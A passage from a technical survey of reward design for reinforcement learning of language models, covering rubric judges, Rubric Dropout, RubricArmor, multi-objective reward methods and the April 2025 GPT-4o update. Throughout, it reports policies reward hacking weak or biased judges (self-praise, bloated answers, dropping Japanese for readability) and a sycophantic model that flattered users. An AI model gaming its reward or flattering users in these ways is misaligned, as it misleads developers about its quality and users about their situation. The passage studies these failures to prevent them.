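With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off, so false credit was accumulating. The rising rate alone wouldn't establish this, because it is a share of new credit and could rise just because the policy is running out of real improvements. With the strong judge, the two rewards rose together. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under the weak judge in medicine, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

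The medical policies were also tested on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Both started at 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The weak judge's scores did not reveal this, because they were highest at or near the end of training. Running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team also tried a test that needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. The gap tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward.

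That test also showed that the untrained model could satisfy most criteria on medical prompts when it was shown them, but often failed to infer them from the prompt alone. The panel scored its answers 0.75 with the criteria visible and 0.25 without them. Training with the weak judge raised the second score only to 0.38.

### How judges misapply criteria

The team used GPT-5.4 to describe what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 false credits and sorted the credits into three kinds. The fever rubric can illustrate all three.

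In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited a response that met only some parts of a criterion. For example, it might credit a response that mentions only breathing trouble as a warning sign when the criterion also asks for unusual drowsiness. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response didn't state, such as advice about the child's weight when the response said only "follow the instructions on the packet". In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related but less precise statement, such as "see a doctor if you're worried" in place of specific symptoms.

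The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both. Clearer criteria might therefore help whichever judge a developer uses. In about a third of the false credits, the judge overlooked one of two or more conditions joined in a single criterion. A rubric writer could split these conditions into separate criteria.

### When the rubric leaves something out

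Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward a bad response if the rubric omitted something important. The fever rubric, for example, doesn't penalize inventing a drug interaction or putting 900 words of background before the urgent advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such omissions by comparing the medical policy from the strong-judge run with the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models chose between the two models' responses, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the medical policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

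The ratings judges gave without the rubric explain the reversal. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Responses had nearly tripled in length, and they contained more false claims because they made more claims overall. The share of a response's claims that were false hardly changed as it satisfied more criteria.

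The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things that a response should include and only 8.6% on errors or content to avoid. It's much easier to list the facts that an answer should mention than to anticipate every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The uneven weighting could explain this difference, but the team didn't retrain the policy with different weights to test it.

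The preference for the original model also depends on how the team instructed the judges. Judges without a rubric were still told to rate conciseness, count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible, but they penalise what the policy had learned to do. On HealthBench prompts, where responses grew less, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

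Judge errors and omissions need different remedies, but a better judge reduced the damage on both measures. In ratings without the rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Why the panel is not the truth

Human experts graded about 3,200 criteria in each domain. Against those grades, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally. This is within the range of agreement between human graders. The strong training judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the credits that it gave and the panel rejected may have been correct.

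The weak judge was clearly worse, at 76.3 and 74.5, which supports the comparison between the two judges. But the experts graded responses from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge. All the graders in the main experiments were language models and may miss the same flaws. The team also trained each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

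### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of this uncertainty by planting a known error in the judge. They model a judge's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$s(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, $B$ is bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. As with a verifier's errors, the policy can learn to exploit the bias but not the random noise. An omission from the rubric acts like a bias too, since it makes the score too high for every response with the unlisted fault.

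The team took an ordinary judge's score as the clean reward and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen trait. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following and medical prompts, testing four traits (specific words, a blessing, self-praise and a particular format). In six of the eight combinations of trait and prompt type, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the clean reward stalled or fell while the total reward kept rising.

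The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In both domains, the policy exploited a trait sooner if the trait had accompanied good responses early in training. Self-praise appeared more often in poor responses, and the policy exploited it last in both domains. The likely reason is that training on real quality also reinforces any trait that good responses share, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

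Self-praise also did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the clean reward raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But after instruction-following training, the self-praising policy scored higher than the clean one (10.5 versus 8.5) on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a language model as judge. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have chosen the wrong policy.

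Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation without seeing the clean reward. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The experiments used one small policy and one planted bias at a time, and the "clean" judge presumably had its own biases.

### Rubric Dropout

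A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose removing a random part of each rubric whenever the policy trains on it. The method scores all the responses in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and draws a new selection at the next step. It needs no extra calls to the judge.

To see what this does, let $d_k$ be the difference between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and its group's average verdict. The response's lead over the group is then $u = \sum_k w_k d_k$. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the lead that remains has

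$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2.$$

Suppose one response leads by four points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both keep an average lead of two points, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for a response that relies on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, not as proof.

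GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen models' outputs during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the gold judge on separate benchmarks. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's gold scores, with late averages covering steps 400 to 600.

| Domain | Peak, full rubric | Peak, 50% dropout | Late average, full rubric | Late average, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
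| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. With dropout, the science policy still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. A developer who could recognise the peak would do better to stop there with the full rubric than to train to the end with dropout. Dropout is most useful when the developer cannot afford a gold judge to find that peak.

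The smaller gains may be due to chance. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout, and those runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training, while the single run without dropout averaged 23.2. The seven-point gain in science is much larger than the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs. Dropout rates from 20% to 50% all helped the larger medical model, but 60% made it slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

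Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can remain when the other is dropped. At a 50% rate, two copies dropped independently are both absent only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so both are absent half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons, but the 2.8-point gain came from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

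Random removal can also suspend a safety criterion. If the aspirin criterion drops out of the fever rubric, Response B earns 10 out of 10 and Response A earns 7, so the dangerous advice scores higher at that step. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they haven't tested this.

### RubricArmor

Dropout can't add missing criteria to a rubric, but the system in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for them before training begins. A language model tries to write a response that satisfies the whole rubric but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

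In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of France. The original rubric checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. RubricArmor adds a check on the stated location.

On nine sets of response pairs, its rubrics gave the better response a higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best existing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.80% when it wrote responses without trying to make them defective. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement didn't come from adding many more criteria.

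The model that writes the rubric can matter more than the attacks. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, RubricArmor raised the accuracy of rubrics from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 62.1% to 73.6%. Rubrics from GLM-5.1 reached 85.4% in one attempt, and the attacks added less than one percentage point.

The team then trained three policies on 2,000 user requests with each kind of rubric, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Some of these leads were small. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, for example, RubricArmor's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next best method.

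RubricArmor needs many model calls for each prompt, and a mistaken quality judge can introduce a bad criterion. It also finds only the defects that its attacker exposes, but a policy may find others during thousands of training steps. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the training reward with a stronger judge's score throughout training. Their indirect evidence of less reward hacking is that the policies kept their advantage after the benchmarks corrected for length and formatting.

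## Combining several objectives in one reward

A rubric uses weights to combine many verdicts, each a 0 or a 1, into one score. But developers often have to combine rewards that have less in common, such as a verifier's verdict on the answer, a length limit and a learned score for harm.

### Scoring each quality separately

Converting annotators' ratings into comparisons discards information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), uses the ratings directly. It builds on a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model, already fitted to comparisons, and adds a layer that predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

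A second, small network reads the prompt and gives each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A prompt that invites a dangerous answer can put most of the weight on safety, while a mathematics question can put almost none there. With $g_i(x)$ for the weight on rating $r_i$, the final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big].$$

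The subtraction is needed because most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and nonnegative weights couldn't cancel this. The team chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The model ArmoRM started from, which was trained only on comparisons, scored 83.6. From that model to ArmoRM, the score rose from 65.1 to 76.8 on difficult chat prompts but fell slightly on ordinary chat. These figures don't separate the benefit of the extra rating data from that of the prompt-dependent weights.

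The weights also come from human choices, because the small network learns them by predicting which response people preferred. They therefore reflect how much each quality influenced the labellers, which may differ from how much that quality matters. If labellers overlooked wrong doses, the network would learn to put too little weight on accuracy.

Detailed ratings are also expensive to collect. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two output layers, one fitted to comparisons and the other to ratings. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 human-rated responses, joint training raised the RewardBench score of the rating layer's averaged outputs from 66.0 to 79.9. With a 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the comparison layer's score from 64.2 to 71.0. Each kind of data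 improves the internal features that both layers use.

The joint model was also harder to exploit. The gold reward kept rising when the team optimised a policy against the joint model, whereas optimising against an ordinary comparison model eventually lowered it. Averaging separately trained comparison and rating models did worse under best-of-n than the comparison model alone, because the rating model was weak. Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model beat one with 70 billion, but only by 89.0 to 88.8.

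### What a weight means

In a weighted sum, $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$, the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their rewards. If correctness has a weight of 2 and concision a weight of 1, gaining one point of correctness increases the total reward as long as it loses less than two points of concision. Whether that trade is good depends on what a point of each reward is worth.

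Suppose a developer trains one reward model on comparisons of medical accuracy and another on comparisons of spelling, then adds their rewards with equal weights. As in the earlier example, 65% of labellers prefer the right dose to the wrong one, a reward gap of 0.62, and 95% prefer the correct spelling, a gap of 2.94. A response with the right dose and a spelling mistake then scores 2.32 points below one with the wrong dose and perfect spelling. If both responses were equally likely before training and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy gives the one with the wrong dose about ten times as often as the other. The developer would have to weight accuracy about 4.8 times as heavily as spelling for the two responses to score the same, and more heavily still to reflect the harm a wrong dose can do.

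GRPO adds another complication because it measures each total reward against the spread of totals in its group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a large group with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little influence on training.

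One reward dominated the other when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with GRPO to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward scored translation quality, and the other scored how easy the Japanese was to read. Training raised readability but lowered quality. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One output was a plain English paraphrase of the source sentence, which earned 0.99 for readability.

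### Compromises that no weights can select

Rescaling the rewards doesn't remove every problem with a weighted sum. Suppose a policy can give three answers to a risky question, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 10 | 0 |
| B: general explanation with precautions | 4 | 4 |
| C: refusal | 0 | 10 |

All three are on the Pareto front, the set of options for which improving one objective means losing on another. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness. A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$ and B always scores 4. For any $w$, either A or C scores at least 5, so B never has the highest score. As $w$ passes 0.5, the highest-scoring answer switches from C, the refusal, to A, the full instructions. If B scored 6 on both qualities, it would have the highest score for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

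The part of the Pareto front that linear weights can select is called the convex coverage set, and B is outside it. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated control tasks, uses this standard term.

A policy that drops B and gives A and C half the time each averages 5 on both objectives, compared with B's 4. But half the users then get full instructions and the other half get a refusal. The KL penalty preserves some of the B answers. If all three answers were equally likely at the start, the weights are equal and $\beta$ is 1, B keeps a probability of 16%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it keeps about 1 in 44,000.

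### GDPO

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to fix a different fault. As noted earlier, when each of two responses can earn two binary rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues argue that the second case should produce a stronger signal, because the better response met both objectives. GDPO calculates the advantage in three steps:

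1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add the results together.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, which covers many prompts, and divide by their standard deviation.

When the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward differs between the responses, so the better response gets 0.71 from the first two steps. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards differ, so the better response gets $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$. (These figures use the sample standard deviation; the population version, used in the worked examples elsewhere, gives 1 and 2.) The third step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, training sometimes failed to converge.

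GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so the scale of a reward doesn't affect the advantages. Multiplying one reward by 100 would change GRPO's advantages greatly but leave GDPO's unchanged.

The first test was tool calling, in which a model must choose the right software function and fill in its arguments. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other, 0 or 1, whether the output followed the required format. Over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was correct in 80.7% of outputs with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led by only 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

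The team also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a group of answers with total rewards of 0 and 2 larger advantages than a group with 0 and 1. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. Dropping the division may still help when there is only a single, noisy reward.

In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, one of the five benchmarks the team used.

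| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO here, but all three models were less accurate than before training. Part of the drop came from shortening the responses, since the untrained models had exceeded the length limit in 71% to 92% of theirs. Across the five benchmarks, GDPO kept more responses within the limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in 10, lower in four and equal in one, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement holds better for length than for accuracy.

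### When separate normalisation misleads

Part of the argument for GDPO is that it produces more distinct advantage values than GRPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captioning, extends this argument to continuous rewards and proves that GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same total. This isn't necessarily a fault, because if the weights express what the developer wants, two responses with the same total are equally good.

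GDPO doesn't always distinguish between responses with the same total reward either. If two responses meet only the first objective and a third meets only the second, each has a total reward of 1. Because each response earns exactly one of the two rewards, the normalised values cancel when the weights are equal. Every response then gets an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would distinguish between them in this case.

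A more serious problem is that normalising each reward discards how far apart the responses' scores are. Suppose a verifier finds one of four responses correct, while a learned style score barely varies. The last column is the sum after GDPO's second step, with equal weights.

| Response | Correctness | Style | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.59 | −1.15 |
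| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.59 | −1.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.56 | 1.15 |

Under GDPO, a wrong answer whose style score is 0.01 higher than the others' gets as much encouragement as the only correct answer. The later batch step doesn't correct this, because GDPO has already divided each reward by its own spread, which makes the two differences the same size. *RAGEN-2* proves that a small spread magnifies noise when there is a single reward, and the same problem should arise for each reward in GDPO, since it divides them all in the same way. GRPO would hide the problem in this example because it divides the total reward, which has a large spread due to the correctness reward.

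Exact rewards can cause problems too, once nearly every response earns them. Suppose half the answers in a group of 16 are correct and only one response, a correct one, is too long. Its correctness contributes 1 to its advantage, but its length contributes −3.87, for a total of −2.87. Each short wrong answer gets −1 for correctness and 0.26 for length, for a total of −0.74. Training therefore discourages the long correct answer more strongly than the wrong ones, although the plain sum would score them equally. This may partly explain why GDPO enforced the length limit so strictly in the mathematics runs, which also used groups of 16.

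Some researchers think the gaps between reward scores should be discarded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which replaces rewards with ranks on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy. A gap of 0.6 might reflect a real difference for some responses and nothing for others. This is a fair reason not to trust every gap, but ranks make near-ties look as decisive as clear wins. A less drastic option is to divide each reward by its typical spread over a large sample of prompts, so that units would no longer matter but a difference of 0.01 would stay small.

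MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group, as GDPO does, but its formula omits GDPO's batch step. Ichihara and colleagues show that with $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, regardless of its variance. In the Japanese translation task, GPT-4o-mini preferred the output of the Llama model trained with MO-GRPO to that of the original model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO and 42.6% for Dr. GRPO. MO-GRPO also came first with the other two base models.

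Sometimes, however, one reward should have more influence than the others. In another experiment with MO-GRPO, the policy chose among 50 options, and three rewards reflected the same hidden value with noise of about 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO learned faster than GRPO, which followed the noisiest reward, but a developer who knew the noise levels would rely almost entirely on the least noisy reward.

### Conditional rewards

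Lowering a weight does not reliably set priorities when one objective is much easier than another. In the mathematics runs, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. With the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the number of responses that were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that number.

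Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. When the correctness and length rewards are simply added, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With the condition, every wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one scores 1 and a short correct one scores 2. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same condition, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its responses were too long.

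*What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. None of its four attempts at normalising rewards separately beat a baseline with such a condition, which it attributes to the added rewards diluting the correctness signal. This evidence is weak because it comes from a brief summary of one project's logs, and one of the runs ran out of memory. The condition also has a drawback, since a wrong answer that the verifier accepts receives both rewards.

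Ye and colleagues rewarded captions for accuracy, coverage of the image and fluency. Long captions cover more and short ones contain fewer errors, so a policy can exploit the coverage or accuracy reward by changing caption length. To keep captions from becoming too long or too short, the team gave the fluency reward only when a caption's length was within a set range relative to a reference caption.

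The new 3-billion-parameter model improved on three benchmarks that measure different aspects of a caption. CapRL, an earlier model of the same size, gained more on the benchmark that uses captions to answer questions (12.6 points against 5.0). But CapRL's captions averaged 403 tokens, and it lost 16.6 points in head-to-head caption comparisons, where the new model gained 30.2.

### Requiring every quality at once

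A sum lets excellence on one quality make up for failure on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, prevent this by transforming each score before adding it:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough on quality $i$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that people prefer the new response to the reference on that quality. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, the sum is the log-probability that people prefer the new response to the reference on every quality.

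Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They prefer a second response to the reference 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. Relative to the reference, the first response has raw scores of 2.20 and 2.20, and the second has −0.20 and 4.60, so both add up to about 4.39. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, and with $\beta$ at 1 the optimal policy favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

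The transformation can also select compromises that no weighted sum would. In the table of three answers to a risky question, if the reference score is 3 for both qualities and $\beta$ is 1, answer B becomes about 11 times as likely as A or C. The curve is steep below the reference and flattens above it, so the policy gains most by improving its weakest quality.

The method needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide, so it uses a reference score as zero. For harmlessness, the team based the reference on variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile of scores from 64 sampled responses to each prompt. These choices largely replace weights, since raising the reference for one quality makes training emphasize that quality more.

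In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than the raw sum did, at every strength of the KL penalty. A separate language model judged the results. The assumption that judgements are independent can fail, for example if raters who spot an invented fact mark the response down on both qualities.

### A limit on harm

Another approach is to set a maximum level of harm instead of a price for it. Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, belongs to this family. If $c(x,y)$ is a score for harm and $d$ the highest average that the developer accepts, the problem is to maximise the usual KL-regularised reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[c] \leq d$. The standard technique subtracts a penalty:

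$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;-\; \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\big).$$

Training raises the weight on harm, $\lambda$, while average harm is above the limit and lowers it while average harm is below. The objective at any moment is still a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weight and the developer chooses only the limit. A limit is easier to explain than a weight, provided a given harm score means the same thing on every prompt.

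A limit on the average can still permit a lot of harm in particular cases. If the policy is allowed to give harmful answers to 1% of all prompts, and medical questions make up 10% of prompts, it can give harmful answers to one in ten medical questions and stay within the limit.

The three answers to the risky question show another weakness: a policy can meet a limit on average harmlessness and still give harmful answers. Suppose the average must be at least 4. Ignoring the KL penalty, the most helpful policy that meets this limit gives full instructions 60% of the time and refuses the other 40%, for an average helpfulness of 6. Answer B meets the limit every time but has a helpfulness of only 4. To get B, the developer would have to apply the limit to each response.

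### Letting users set the weights

When objectives are matters of taste, the developer can use different weights for different people. Training a separate policy for each set of weights takes a lot of compute, so several methods train one policy that takes the weights as an input. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the system draws a set of weights and scores the policy's response by the weighted sum of the rewards.

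The results depend on which weights the policy practises on. Of three fixed sampling schemes, the one that concentrated on balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, changes the sampling as training proceeds:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, w)}\big[w \cdot r(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

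$\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution over sets of weights that add up to 1, and $\alpha$ controls which sets are common. Each round first shifts $\alpha$ towards the weights on which the current policy performs worst, then trains the policy on weights drawn from the new distribution. To shift $\alpha$, MAESTRO uses something close to each reward's rank within the batch, so that rewards with large values don't dominate the choice of weights.

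The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way and asked it which animals one could hunt for fun. It listed animals when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness. MAESTRO's trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness matched or beat those of eleven separately trained policies, and training took 9 GPU hours instead of 102. Its advantage remained when the team rescored the responses with reward models not used in training, but no people judged the responses.

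The policy still learns from a weighted sum of raw rewards, so "50% harmless" can mean different things with different reward models, and the policy may be unable to learn some compromises between objectives. User-set weights are also poorly suited to preventing serious harms, because a user can set the weight on harmlessness to zero.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong when the company changed the rewards used to train GPT-4o. OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the models behave. An update that finished rolling out on 25 April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

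OpenAI believes that the changes in its GPT-4o update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User votes can favour agreeable answers, and other changes, including one to the model's use of memory from past conversations, may have contributed. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no weights or measurements. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

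Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and a simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the existing reward puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and two changes each shift the reward by 0.6 points towards the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.4 points ahead, but both together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to favour it.

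OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well. Such trials count thumbs-up votes, among other things, so this one partly measured the signal that the update had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial had liked it.

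## Using a verifier and a reward model together

A verifier gives every accepted response the same reward, so a clear solution gets no more than a barely readable one. It also doesn't distinguish between rejected responses, whether they contain one slip in the last line or make no sense. When all the responses in a group pass or all fail, the group gives GRPO no training signal. A reward model can rank correct answers by quality and separate near misses from nonsense, and it may give a high score to a correct answer that the verifier rejected because of its format.

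A reward model is a poor replacement for the verifier, though. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 92% of the correct responses but also 46% of the wrong ones when any score of at least 1 counted as a pass. Raising the threshold to 7 lowered these figures to 62% and 18%, both worse than the checker's.

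### How HERO combines them

The team's method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses the verifier for the large differences in reward and the reward model for the small ones. It works in four steps:

1. The verifier sorts the responses to a prompt into an accepted set and a rejected set.
2. Within each set, HERO rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled score $u$.
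3. Each response then receives the reward

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the verifier accepts it,} \\ -\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejects it.} \end{cases}$$

4. HERO multiplies the rewards for a prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores.

The team set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check. Accepted responses then earn between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05, so the ranges can't overlap. For other problems, it set both constants to 0.1.

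If $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for a prompt and $\bar s$ its running average, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\,\sigma\big(k(s - \bar s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. With limits of 0.5 and 2 and $k = 5$, a prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25, and one whose spread is a full point higher gets 1.99. (The paper's appendix gives different constants: 0.4, 3 and 6.) The idea is to concentrate training on prompts where the responses really differ, but a wide spread can also come from an erratic reward model.

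GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this weight, so the weight must apply to the advantages, or the division must go.

### Which errors remain

Suppose a policy gives four answers to the earlier question about a train journey of 2 hours 45 minutes. A weak verifier accepts any response that contains the reference answer word for word. The scores are invented, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. The last three columns give GRPO advantages.

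| Response | Verifier | Model score | HERO reward | Verifier only | Model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right answer, no explanation | Accepts | 2 | 0.9 | 1.00 | −1.39 | 0.78 |
| B: six durations, one of them right | Accepts | 5 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.18 |
| C: "165 minutes", clearly explained | Rejects | 4 | −0.1 | −1.00 | −0.28 | −1.18 |
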